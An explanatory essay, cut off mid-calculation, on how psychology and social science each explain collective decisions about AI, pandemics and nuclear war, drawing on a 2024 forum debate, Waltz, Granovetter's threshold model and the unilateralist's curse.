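# Psychology or social science: how to study collective decisions on AI, pandemics and nuclear war

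## What is the dispute about?

Societies decide collectively whether to stockpile vaccines, how fast to build advanced AI and when to threaten to use nuclear weapons. These decisions affect *global catastrophic risks*, which are risks of worldwide harm from events such as nuclear war, a severe pandemic or loss of control over advanced AI. Researchers disagree about how to explain such decisions. A *psychology-centred approach* explains them mainly by individuals' values, beliefs, judgments and traits. For example, a president might gamble in a crisis because he is overconfident. A *social-science approach* explains them mainly by institutions, culture, politics and economics. The president might gamble because an election is six weeks away and nobody below him has the authority to refuse. (Universities often count individual psychology among the social sciences, but the term excludes it here.)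 An *institution* is a lasting set of rules, roles and procedures that shapes what people can do and the consequences they face, such as a law that requires laboratories to report accidents.

The disagreement is decades old, but a comment thread from 29 November 2024 captures it concisely. *New Global Priorities Institute research agendas* (Global Priorities Institute, 2024) announced three documents that day on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. The institute (GPI) was a research centre at Oxford that studied which of the world's problems most deserve attention. Its earlier agenda had covered philosophy and economics. It now added an agenda for psychology, on the grounds that critical decisions on AI, pandemic preparedness and nuclear conflict "depend on human psychology". Within ninety minutes, a reader had objected, a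 psychologist at the institute had replied, and the two had found that they mostly agreed.

### What the agenda covers

The Global Priorities Institute's *Psychology and Behavioral Science Research Agenda* (2024) is mostly a list of questions, which Lucius Caviola and six co-authors meant to inspire researchers at Oxford and elsewhere. On catastrophic risks in general, they ask whether people underestimate the danger, and whether the public is more hopeful about risky technologies than experts are. On AI, they ask how worried AI researchers are and why, and which cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgment) could undermine attempts to make advanced systems do what humans want. On pandemics, they ask whether biologists underrate the chance that a virus escapes from the laboratory or that somebody misuses their results. On nuclear war, they ask whether Americans, Russians, Chinese and Indians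 think differently about disarmament, and which messages make people take the threat seriously. They also ask how to recognise malevolent leaders and why people support them.

The agenda covers institutions as well as psychology. Caviola and his co-authors open its section on policy and institutions by calling change in both a key route to a better future. They propose testing new institutional designs, such as some form of representation for future generations, and ask how likely an AI arms race is. They also ask how the psychology of policymakers differs from that of the general public. This question concerns the *elite-public gap*, the difference between how officials or leaders and ordinary people respond to the same choice. For example, surveyed citizens might approve a missile strike that serving ministers would reject, and a researcher who had surveyed only citizens would then have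 learned rather little about the strike.

Still, the agenda treats institutions mostly as places where thinking goes wrong or as means of correcting it. Hardly any of its questions concern how agencies compete for money, or why one country has a regulator and its neighbour has none. In the section on rationality, the authors go well beyond the announcement, writing that some of the worst possible outcomes, such as nuclear war and misaligned AI, are "likely driven by misjudgments and suboptimal decision making". This is a strong causal claim, since a war can also result from sound judgments made in a bad situation, and they give no argument for it there.

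### The objection and the reply

The objector was jackva, a forum user whose profile lists their job as climate research lead at Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation. In two comments, jackva made three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

One disagreement is about variance. According to jackva, decisions of this kind happen in social and institutional settings, and most of the variance in outcomes arguably comes from differences in institutions, culture, politics and economics. A factor's *share of variance* is the part of the differences between outcomes, in a given set of cases, that goes with differences in that factor. If fifty countries have different death rates in a pandemic, and 30% of those differences go with the age of the population, then age has a share of 30%. However it is calculated, the share depends on the set of cases. A constitution has no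 share among leaders who held the same office under it, but constitutional differences may have a large share when democracies are compared with dictatorships. In the thread, jackva named no set of cases and offered no figures, so the claim was a hunch, though many political scientists would agree with it.

Another claim, about emergence, is that societal outcomes cannot be reduced to individual psychology because they arise from the strategic interaction of billions of people. *Aggregation* is the process by which many individual choices produce one collective outcome, as when an election turns millions of votes into one government. It can produce results that nobody wanted. In a *collective action problem*, each party does what suits it and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, two states may both arm themselves out of caution and end up poorer and no safer. A researcher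 who knew only that both governments wanted peace would make the wrong prediction. The emergence claim is probably the safest of the three, but it is narrower than it looks, because individual psychology may still make a large difference to an outcome that cannot be reduced to it.

The remaining claim is about research effort. jackva wrote that if somebody set out to understand decision-making on catastrophic risks, one would expect a team of historians, political scientists, economists and social psychologists. Psychology and behavioural science would make up "maybe" 5–20% of the work, a range jackva gave without a calculation. The announcement partly answers this claim, because GPI published an economics agenda on the same day that covers governance, policy and catastrophic risks, so psychology was one of three documents. But history, political science and sociology got no document at all.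 This bothered jackva more, who thinks that effective altruists undervalue every social science except economics. jackva suggested that with more people trained in policy and the social sciences, the movement would likely have taken up AI governance sooner. That may be true, but nobody in the thread tested it, and it is hard to see how one would.

Caviola replied within half an hour. He agreed that social and institutional contexts are important, and pointed out that his own field, social psychology, already studies people in such contexts. He still considers individual values, beliefs and judgments essential because they shape how people deal with institutions, respond to cultural norms and decide together, but he called this one angle among others. As an example, he mentioned his work on the reputational risk of warning about dangers to society. An official who suspects that an outbreak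 is coming, for instance, may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. That fear comes from how colleagues, journalists and superiors treat people who raise false alarms, which depends in turn on their own judgments. Explaining the official's silence therefore involves both psychology and institutions.

Caviola is often describing an *interaction*, in which the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. A reckless leader is far more dangerous if he can order an attack alone than if a cabinet has to consent. There may be no good answer to what percentage of the danger comes from the leader and what percentage from the rules, since each matters only in combination with the other. This is awkward for anyone, including jackva, who wants to assign each factor a share of the outcome.

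By the second comment, jackva said that their views were relatively close and expressed great admiration for Caviola's work. So everyone in this dispute accepts that psychology matters and that other things matter too. They disagree about how much it matters and what that implies for a research programme.

### Three meanings of "depend on psychology"

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because GPI's announcement says that decisions depend on psychology, which can mean at least three things.

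- **Passage:** every decision passes through somebody's mind.
- **Difference:** where outcomes differ, they differ because minds differ.
- **Leverage:** changing minds is the best means of changing outcomes.

The passage reading is true but nearly trivial. It applies to buying bread as much as to nuclear strategy, so it is not enough alone to determine what to study. The other two readings are substantial claims about the world, and neither follows from the passage reading.

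In an invented case, the health ministers of twenty countries each decide whether to keep a reserve of masks. In ten countries, a statute requires a reserve and funds it. In the other ten, the minister would have to take the money from hospitals a year before an election. The twenty ministers are equally intelligent, equally public-spirited and equally bad at imagining a pandemic, but only the ten with the statute keep a reserve. Passage is true here, because each decision went through a minister's mind. Difference is false, because no difference between the ministers explains why only some countries have masks. Leverage is also false, because enacting the statute in the other ten countries would work, but a course in probabilistic reasoning would do little. Their ministers would be better informed but no more willing to take money from hospitals before an election.

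Real health ministries may be nothing like this. The case proves only that we need evidence to infer the other readings from the passage reading.

A factor can also explain much of the difference between countries without offering much leverage, and the reverse is possible. Suppose every government underrates pandemics to the same degree. That error explains none of the variance between countries, but it may still be why all of them are unprepared, and correcting it would help everywhere. This matters for the 2024 exchange because a good part of GPI's agenda concerns errors that most people are thought to share. Even if jackva's variance claim is correct, it doesn't count against that part of the agenda.

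In the opposite case, difference is true but leverage fails, because a leader's temperament tips the balance between war and peace and nobody can change it while the leader is in office. One might instead keep people whose temperament makes war more likely out of office. The Global Priorities Institute suggests that psychometric tests, which are standardised measures of traits and reasoning, could help identify who is fit for high-stakes decisions. Psychology can supply such tests, but they change nothing until some body has the authority to make candidates sit them and to act on the results, which is a matter of institutions.

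In behavioural policy, an *i-frame* approach treats a problem as one of individual behaviour, while an *s-frame* approach treats it as one of the system of rules in which people act. Someone worried about leaks from laboratories can train the staff to be careful (i-frame) or license the laboratories and pay for inspectors (s-frame). The leverage reading, in its usual form, relies on the i-frame. Caviola and his co-authors do so only with reservations. Their practical proposals include courses in rational thinking, but they also hope that psychological research will help others to design institutions, and they warn that programmes to change behaviour may have only short-lived effects.

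The distinction also weakens the link between jackva's claim about variance and the figure of 5–20%, because a factor's share of the variance does not determine what share of a research budget it should get. The value of a further study depends on how much is already known and whether anyone can act on the answer. A factor that explains 10% of the variance and that a ministry could change next year may deserve more attention than one that explains 60% and that nobody can change. jackva partly concedes this by asking where the best leverage points are, which is a different and arguably better question than where the variance is.

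### Images and levels

Political scientists had already met this dispute when they tried to explain war. In *Man, the State, and War*, Waltz (1959) sorted the explanations into three "images". The first locates the cause of war in human beings, the second in the internal structure of states, and the third in the international system, where no authority stands above states. Waltz recalled in a later preface that he came upon the scheme in the spring of 1951, while cramming for an oral examination at Columbia University. He could not understand why authors who wrote on the same subject kept contradicting one another, and decided that they were looking for the cause in different places.

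Waltz first called these places "levels of analysis", and the discipline kept the phrase. A *level of analysis* is the kind of unit in which one looks for a cause: the person, the organisation, the state or the relations between states. One can look for the origins of the First World War in the Kaiser's character, the German army's mobilisation plans, the German constitution or the European alliances. Waltz himself switched to "image" after his wife persuaded him that it was the better word, because people who think in levels easily come to believe that the choice among them is a matter of taste.

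Waltz did not think it was. He gave most weight to the third image, and argued that balances of power result from the condition in which all states exist, not from the malevolence of men or of states. A government may start a war today because it fears that a tolerable balance will tip against it tomorrow. That fear is a psychological state, but if nearly anyone in the same office would have felt it, studying the particular person who did will not explain much. In that case the passage reading is true and the difference reading is false. Waltz's argument is some sixty-five years older than the forum thread. One chapter of his book also addresses an earlier version of the GPI agenda, concerning what the behavioural sciences might do to reduce violence between states.

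Waltz was less one-sided than this suggests. In a later essay, *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, he rejected the idea that an inborn lust for power is enough by itself to cause war, but he wanted to add the effects of structure to state-level explanations, not replace them. The priority he gave to the system is also open to challenge. *Understanding Man, the State, and War* (2009) identifies conceptual and logical errors in his reasoning for it, and traces them partly to his not having worked out how to fit the three images together.

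In *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations* (1961), J. David Singer observed that researchers in any field can study the parts or the whole, such as the cars or the traffic jam, and that social psychologists and sociologists had long argued about this. He compared two levels, the international system and the national state, and found that each gives a distorted picture, as every flat map distorts the globe. Those who study the system tend to exaggerate its power over states and to treat states as if they were all alike and nothing inside them mattered. Those who study states tend to exaggerate the differences between them. Singer thought the state level took much more work but was better for explanation, because researchers can follow how a government arrives at a policy, while the system level offers only correlations.

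The lower level also raised the question of whether to explain a policy by the facts of a government's situation or by the facts as its members perceived them. Singer set out arguments for both answers. The argument for including perceptions is that only people have experiences and expectations, so an account that leaves them out omits the link between the outside world and the decision. The argument against is that an explanation need not include every step in the causal chain, and that perceptions are hard to observe reliably. He borrowed an illustration that supports both sides. A man who steps out of a tenth-storey window will fall whatever he believes about gravity, but his beliefs strongly influence whether he steps out.

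Singer declined to say which level of analysis was better. He asked researchers to choose one for each study and keep to it throughout.

In *Integrating Levels of Analysis in World Politics* (2001), James Lee Ray later pointed out that Waltz and Singer meant different things by "levels". Waltz's levels are where causes lie, while Singer's are the entities whose behaviour one wants to explain. If the dispute is over causes, Ray argues, researchers can put personal, national and international factors into one statistical model and compare how strongly each is associated with the outcome, although it is harder to give such a model a coherent theory. Such a comparison cannot settle a dispute over what to explain, even in principle.

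Both quarrels are present in the 2024 thread. The claim about variance, like Waltz's, is about which causes are strong, and data can in principle bear on it. But GPI had written that *decisions* depend on psychology, and jackva answered with the variance in *outcomes*. Explaining a decision to close the borders is different from explaining how many people then die in the epidemic. Somebody could consistently hold that the character of a few officials explains the decision, while hospitals, housing and the conduct of neighbouring countries explain most of the death toll. Singer had already warned that findings about parts and findings about wholes do not simply add up. He wrote that when two great powers fall into conflict, the whole system tends to split into two camps, while from the viewpoint of one of those powers, the same events consist of pressing weaker neighbours to join its side.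 Both statements may be true, but each needs its own kind of evidence. To get from one to the other, a researcher has to work out how the separate choices of the powers and their neighbours combine to produce the two camps.

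## How do individual choices add up to a collective outcome?

Sociologists have argued since the nineteenth century about whether explaining a collective outcome ever requires more than facts about individuals. *Methodological individualism* is the view that it does not, because a complete explanation of any social event would consist of what particular people believed, wanted and did. Max Weber gave the classic statement of this view in *Economy and Society* (1922). He argued that although people speak of states and companies as if they acted, sociologists should treat them as patterns in the actions of individuals, since only individuals act for reasons that others can understand. Émile Durkheim had taken the opposite side in *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895). He thought that sociologists should explain one social fact by another and distrust explanations that go directly from psychology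 to society, because laws, currencies and customs exist before any given person is born and constrain that person from outside. His best-known evidence was that a country's suicide rate stayed much the same from year to year, although different people died.

Philosophers later sharpened both positions. J. W. N. Watkins, an individualist, accepted in 1957 that an economist can explain inflation by full employment, but he called this a half-way explanation, complete only when somebody has traced both to the beliefs, dispositions and situations of individuals. Maurice Mandelbaum had raised the standard difficulty for individualism two years earlier in *Societal Facts*. A customer hands a slip of paper to a bank teller and receives money. To explain this to a visitor from a society without banks, one has to mention the bank and the teller's role in it, and any description of what the customer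 and teller believe will mention the bank and that role again. An individualist may answer that a bank is only people and their expectations, but even if that is true, the answer gains little because the expectations are about the bank.

Karl Popper's position is the most useful one for the 2024 exchange because he accepted individualism, the view that only individuals act, but still denied that psychology explains society. He argued that much of social life consists of results nobody intended, which can't be inferred from what any individual thinks or wants. Someone who urgently wants a house doesn't want house prices to rise, but helps raise them by entering the market as a buyer. If Popper was right, jackva's claim that societal outcomes do not reduce to individual psychology can be true even if society consists only of people. Defending the claim requires some account of how actions combine,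 but not group minds or social forces.

### Coleman's diagram

The American sociologist James Coleman drew the problem as a diagram in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). Social conditions are at the top left and a social outcome is at the top right. Below them are individuals' beliefs and aims on the left and their actions on the right. A sociologist following Durkheim draws an arrow straight across the top, from conditions to outcome. Coleman wanted researchers to take the lower route and explain how conditions shape individuals' beliefs and aims, how these lead to actions, and how the actions combine into an outcome.

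A law that compensates poultry farmers for birds killed to stop a flu outbreak changes what a farmer expects to lose by reporting a sick flock. Each farmer weighs that loss against the trouble of an inspection and decides whether to report. Whether the outbreak stops depends on how the farmers' decisions combine and how the virus spreads. Honest reporting by ninety farmers out of a hundred may stop it, but may achieve almost nothing if the other ten sell live birds at the same market.

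Coleman thought that social scientists were worst at explaining the step from individual actions to a collective outcome. His example was Weber's account of capitalism, in which Protestant doctrine gave believers certain values and those values changed their economic conduct. Even if both claims are correct, a capitalist economy needs employers, workers and markets that fit together, as well as diligent, thrifty people.

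Psychologists mostly study the bottom of the diagram and part of the way down. Even a perfect psychology of farmers, ministers or AI researchers would not explain how their choices combine into a collective outcome, though the diagram doesn't show how much of the full explanation each arrow provides.

### One person in a crowd of a hundred

A model of riots by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows most clearly how much can go wrong at that step. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) considers people choosing between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, where the appeal of each depends on how many others choose it. A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must have joined before he joins too. Someone with a threshold of 0 will break a window alone, while someone with a threshold of 80 will join only after eighty others have, perhaps because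 the police are then unlikely to arrest him.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one person.

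In symbols, let *F*(*x*) be the proportion of the crowd whose thresholds are *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the proportion rioting at time *t*. At the next moment the proportion is

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)],

and the process stops at the first level where *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the altered crowd that happens at one person, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower.

The average thresholds in the two crowds are 49.50 and 49.51, a difference too small for an opinion poll to detect. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other, but both reports would be wrong about the people. In his view, knowing what everyone wants and believes is usually necessary to explain such an event but not sufficient, because one also needs a model of how the preferences interact.

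This strongly supports the emergence claim, which is what people usually cite the model for, but it also supports the psychologist. The two squares differed only in one person's disposition, so the difference reading from the previous section is true here, and the outcomes differ because minds differ. But the average, which is what most attitude surveys report, is the wrong place to look for that difference.

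The result also holds for less artificial thresholds. Granovetter gave the crowd thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only their spread. As the spread grows, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. He admits that the jump has no obvious sociological explanation, since the only change in the crowd is that its thresholds vary very slightly more.

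Chance also matters. Suppose a whole city has the first square's mix of thresholds, with 1% of people at each level, and a random hundred gather on a given evening. There is a 37% chance that nobody with threshold 0 turns up, in which case nobody riots. There is a further 14% chance that exactly one such person comes and nobody with threshold 1 does, in which case that person riots alone. So on about half of all evenings there is at most one rioter, even though the same city could produce a riot of a hundred. A researcher who compares two cities to find the social conditions that made one of them riot may therefore be trying to explain a difference that is due to chance.

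Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that each person in Granovetter's model waits until exactly the right number of others have joined. They simulated the same bell curve, at the critical spread, with people who occasionally act too early or too late, about 3% of the time on average. These errors made the outcome more predictable in large crowds. Without them, about a quarter of the simulated crowds of 100 ended in a riot that almost everyone joined, and in the rest the riot died out. With them, every crowd ended in a full riot, because someone always joined too early when the riot would otherwise have stalled. Crowds of 1,000 reached a full riot even faster, but in groups of ten the outcome stayed almost as unpredictable as it was without errors.

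That contrast matters for catastrophic risks, though neither model is about them. If millions of citizens are deciding whether to wear masks, the general level of willingness may predict the outcome fairly well. But if eight governments or five companies are deciding whether to halt dangerous work, each on condition that enough others do, the outcome depends heavily on exactly who they are. A survey of average attitudes would therefore be least informative when the fewest people decide.

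Both studies are calculations. Granovetter did not test his model on a real crowd, and thresholds are hard to measure before the event. Some experimental evidence supports tipping points of this general kind. Yang and Sandberg (2023) review research on how groups solve problems in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*. They report that Centola and colleagues could overturn a convention in the laboratory once about 25% of a group committed to a new one.

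Thresholds depend on people's circumstances as well as their psychology. Granovetter expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than teachers with it, because they are easier to dismiss. Timidity may also raise a threshold, but Granovetter's model takes thresholds as given, so it cannot be used to decide whether to address teachers' timidity or their contracts.

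### When everyone may lose

People in Granovetter's crowd at least do what they want. A collective action problem is worse because everyone gets an outcome they dislike. Suppose ten governments can each pay $1 million into a shared network for detecting outbreaks, and every million paid saves each of the ten $300,000. A government that pays gets back only $300,000 of its own million, so it loses $700,000 whatever the others do. Yet if all ten pay, each spends $1 million and saves $3 million, while if all ten refuse, none of them gains anything. The same problem arises whenever a contributor gets back less than it gives up, but the group as a whole gets back more.

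Each of these governments has judged its situation correctly, but its values still affect whether it pays. A government that valued a dollar saved abroad at 26 cents saved at home would pay, because its $1 million saves the other nine governments $2.7 million. An entirely selfish government would also pay under a treaty that fined non-payers more than $700,000. The two remedies work equally well in the model, so choosing between them requires evidence about real governments.

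Catastrophes often have a different structure, in which the group must do enough or lose everything. Milinski and colleagues (2008) built a laboratory game on this pattern in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. Six students each received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, the students kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the version. Ten groups played each version. Five reached the target when the risk was 90%, one did at 50%, and none did at 10%.

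The failures at 10% risk are not very alarming. Contributing a fair share of the target, €20, left a student with €20 for certain if the group reached it, while a student who paid nothing in a failing group could expect €36 on average. At 90% risk the figures are €20 and €4, so every student was better off contributing as long as the others did, yet half of the groups still failed. Greed alone does not explain this, because a student who suspects that the others will fall short also has good reason to keep her money. If enough students suspect this, the group will fail.

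Groups cooperated far more when the risk was higher, so beliefs about the danger clearly made a difference. But the experimenters told the students what the risk was, and no government knows the risk of an engineered pandemic or an accident with advanced AI. If people tend to underrate these dangers, as the Global Priorities Institute suspects in its agenda, they may treat a 90% risk as though it were 10%. Psychology therefore matters through how people judge the risk, even though the payoffs create the dilemma.

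In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had groups of ten contribute units to avoid a loss. The target was either 150 units or an unknown amount between 100 and 200. Most groups succeeded when they knew the target, and nearly all failed when they did not. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did little harm. Incentives again explain the difference. If a group knows it needs 150 units and has 149, whoever contributes the last one prevents the loss for everyone, including herself. If the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more unit within that range lowers the chance of a loss by only one percentage point, which can be worthwhile for the group but not for the person who contributes it. Nobody knows how much laboratory safety is enough to prevent a catastrophe, so the game with the uncertain target is probably the closer match.

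These designs cannot separate failures of understanding from failures of cooperation, because every player faces both at once. *Stage 1 Registered Report*, a plan for a study of collective decisions under extinction risk, proposes to separate them by having people face the same gamble alone and in a group. If people take reckless risks even when alone, they have not understood the odds, but if they do so only in the group, the problem is cooperation. The researchers would then compare two remedies, teaching players the best strategy and letting the group coordinate by a vote. This is about as direct a test of the dispute as a laboratory allows, but the study has no results yet.

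### The unilateralist's curse

A group can also reach a bad outcome when its members share a goal and nobody is tempted to cheat. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a team of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the work might help others build defences or a weapon. Most of the team think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the work at a conference, and soon everyone knows. In this problem, the *unilateralist's curse*, any one member can act for the whole group, so the most optimistic member decides. The larger the group, the further that member's estimate of the action's value is likely to be above the truth.

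If each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful release to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If ten actors each err independently 5% of the time, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty actors it is 64%. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, the actors' errors in estimating an action's value follow a bell curve, and the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero. Each actor then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action to be good, and with four actors the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about one half.

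The actors in this model are altruistic and as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The group as a whole still leans towards action, although no member does. A psychologist who tested each member for recklessness would find none.

If a release instead needed votes from at least six of the same ten actors, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 40% to about three in a million. Reducing it from 40% to just 5% by improving their judgment would require cutting each person's error rate from 5% to about 0.5%. This comparison overstates the benefit of voting because it assumes that people's errors are independent. If all ten erred together, for example because they had read the same misleading article, the chance of a mistake would be 5% under either rule. Real experts fall somewhere between these two cases, and how strongly their errors are correlated is partly a psychological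 question.

Rules that require every party's consent can also produce the opposite fault, because the most pessimistic party decides and good proposals fail. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes only express national interest, but others may come from an honest mistake about the common good.

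It is unclear how much damage the curse does outside the model. One example in the original article is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. Others could have introduced rabbits but had not. The descendants of Austin's rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Other cases are less clear, such as the decision of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, to work out and print the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb as a protest against nuclear secrecy. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay posted online, emphasises the original article's concession that the historical record does not clearly favour its advice. The critic has a point, since dissidents and inventors also act without permission. In a reply to the original article, Armstrong (2016) argues that the curse matters most for unlikely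 disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where experience offers little correction. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. When challenged, the scientists tended to fall back on ordinary safety assessments such as internal review.

Thoughtful actors could in principle avoid the unilateralist's curse on their own. Someone about to act alone can ask why nobody else has. If the others have seen similar evidence and held back, that is a reason to doubt one's own optimism. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an actor's estimate of an action's value should be before they take it. A lone decision-maker can act on any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations with two actors and to 1 with four.

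*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, another essay posted online, takes this reasoning further. If everyone else holds back out of caution, their silence no longer reveals what they think, and one may as well trust one's own judgment again. But they can all follow that argument too. The way out of the circle is for each person who thinks the paper useful to publish it only with a certain probability. Suppose that fifteen researchers are each right 75% of the time, that useful and harmful papers are equally common, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Each optimist should then publish with a probability of about 15%. The essay's model gives these chances of a mistake:

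| How the fifteen decide | A harmful paper appears | A useful paper does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own judgment | 99% | almost 0% |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

So ideal reasoning, which few people could manage, removes more than half of the harmful publications, and an ordinary vote removes nearly all of them. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper that preceded the article, show that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, removes the curse. They prefer that people defer to laws and customs that already discourage acting alone, and sum up the attitude as "comply in action, defy in thought". This is hard for somebody who believes that the law is about to cause a disaster, and it helps only where such laws exist.

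### Whether people allow for the curse

How much the rule matters depends on how people behave without it. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on this with 1,518 participants, and three supplementary experiments with 847. Caviola, the psychologist from the forum thread, is one of its four authors. Some experiments gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges. In others, members of the public played games for money. In each case, any one of several people could impose an outcome on everyone. They all had the same goal, but each had different information about whether the outcome would serve it.

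The participants did not decide optimally. They often imposed an outcome when their own information only slightly favored it, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, so they sometimes declined to impose an outcome that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often. Fear of responsibility reduced this problem when only a few people could impose the outcome and they knew that the stakes were high.

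One of the games shows what "too often" means. A prize is in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each member gets a private hint and is told the probability, between 51% and 100%, that it is correct. *Unilateralist*, a simulation Baldava wrote for a course in 2025, approximates the players' behaviour with simple formulas. For small prizes, a typical player insisted on B once the hint was about 76% reliable, and this hardly changed with the size of the group. In a group of three, that is close to the optimum, which Baldava puts at about 75%. In a group of forty, the optimum is about 96%, but the typical player required only 77%. The exact figures deserve little weight because they are one modeller's rough fits. If the pattern is right, though, people behave sensibly in small groups without having understood the problem, and insist on B too readily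 as the group grows.

The professionals are the most valuable part of the evidence, because so much research of this kind uses only students and online volunteers. But they were still answering questions about imaginary cases. A judge who says she would go ahead doesn't face the colleagues trying to talk her out of it, or the risk to her career, that she usually would in a real institution.

In the seminar *The Psychology of Global Catastrophic Risk & the Unilateralist's Curse*, Caviola (2024) presented the curse as one sign that individual psychology is poorly equipped to manage very powerful technology. Bostrom and colleagues had derived the same curse without assuming any psychological defect, but the two accounts are compatible. When one person can act alone, honest disagreement produces the problem, and people's failure to allow for that disagreement leaves most of the problem in place.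 How much harm this failure does depends on the rules, and it does hardly any where a committee has to approve every release.

### From persons to states

Scholars of international relations call the step from individual choices to collective outcomes the *aggregation problem*. Most of their theories are about states, ministries, parties and rebel groups, while psychologists collect evidence about individuals. *Research Bets and Behavioral IR* (Powell, 2017) is a sceptical essay by the political scientist Robert Powell, published in an *International Organization* supplement on behavioural research in world politics. Powell sees two ways to bring psychology into these theories. A theorist can keep the state as the actor and assume it has a human bias, such as taking greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. However, the experiments that established the bias tested people, so they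 only weakly support the assumption about states. Alternatively, the theorist can make individuals the actors and work up from their choices to the collective outcome. Powell thinks this is more faithful to the evidence, but it runs into long-standing obstacles that the discipline has mostly not overcome.

Janice Gross Stein, who has long applied psychology to foreign policy, wrote in the same supplement about what she called the field's micro-foundations, the assumptions about individuals on which theories of states rest. Both essays concern the gap between a leader's judgment and a state's policy. To draw conclusions about the policy from findings about the leader, researchers also need some account of advisers, ministries and legislatures.

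Powell's objection is sound, but it also applies to the theories that behavioural scholars want to improve on, because treating a state as a rational actor with settled preferences is an equally large leap. Suppose three ministers in a crisis must choose between talks, a blockade and a missile strike. The first prefers talks to a blockade and a blockade to a strike. The second prefers the blockade, then the strike, then talks. The third prefers the strike, then talks, then the blockade. Each minister's preferences are consistent, but by two votes to one the cabinet prefers talks to a blockade, a blockade to a strike, and a strike to talks. The cabinet has no settled preference, so the outcome depends on the order of voting. If the chair first puts the blockade against the strike and then the winner against talks, the cabinet chooses talks. If she first puts talks against the blockade and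 then the winner against the strike, it chooses the strike. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. They are no reason to prefer a model of a rational state to a model of a biased one, but they are a reason to study who sets the agenda.

Behavioural scholars have replied to Powell in several ways. Gildea (2020), in *Psychology and aggregation in International Relations*, argues that the problem may be overstated and is more hopeful about what political psychology can do despite it. Davis and McDermott (2021), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Behavioral IR*, still treat aggregation as a methodological problem, and expect help from behavioural epigenetics, which studies how genetic inheritance and social surroundings together influence behaviour. This might explain why members of a group come to resemble one another, but it is harder to see how it would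 show which of three ministers gets his way.

In 2022, Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, and three colleagues studied biases that push people towards confrontation, such as thinking less of an offer because an opponent made it. In three large experiments, groups were as biased as individuals. Whether the group had a leader or decided as equals made no significant difference, and diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones. These results count against a common reason for discounting psychology, which is that groups correct their members' errors, including a leader's bias, before they decide. Research on teamwork gives that reason some support. Yang and Sandberg report a consensus that the way members interact matters more for a group's performance than their individual skill, although the interaction itself depends partly on a personal trait, the ability to read social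 cues.

If that result holds for real cabinets, a psychologist who finds a bias in individual ministers can expect the cabinet to show it too. This answers much of Powell's objection, since the step from one person to a small group was supposed to be one of the difficult ones. The experiments didn't test the larger steps, from a small group to a whole government and then to several governments interacting. Their groups had no ministries competing for money, no legislature to satisfy, and no rival government deciding at the same time how to respond.

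## Can the share of an outcome that is due to individuals be measured?

A researcher could try to use statistics to settle jackva's claim that institutions and other social conditions account for most of the variance in outcomes. This would involve collecting many cases, recording who decided and under which rules, and calculating how much of the difference between outcomes is associated with each. The method, called *variance decomposition*, divides the *variance* (the average squared distance of the cases from their mean) among several factors. Biologists, economists and management scholars have used it for decades. It always produces shares, but they depend partly on facts unrelated to how strongly leaders or institutions affect events.

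### The same causes with different shares

Suppose that every country has some chance each year of making a catastrophic decision. Under a cautious leader, the chance is 2% in any regime. Under a reckless leader, it is 4% if the regime constrains him, perhaps because a cabinet has to consent, and 20% if it does not. Half the leaders in each kind of regime are reckless, and 10% of regimes are unconstrained.

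The countries then fall into four groups. Constrained regimes with a cautious leader make up 45% of them, and constrained regimes with a reckless leader another 45%. Unconstrained regimes with each kind of leader make up 5%. The average risk is

0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 4 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 3.8%.

The total variance, in squared percentage points, is

0.45 × (2 − 3.8)² + 0.45 × (4 − 3.8)² + 0.05 × (2 − 3.8)² + 0.05 × (20 − 3.8)² = 14.76.

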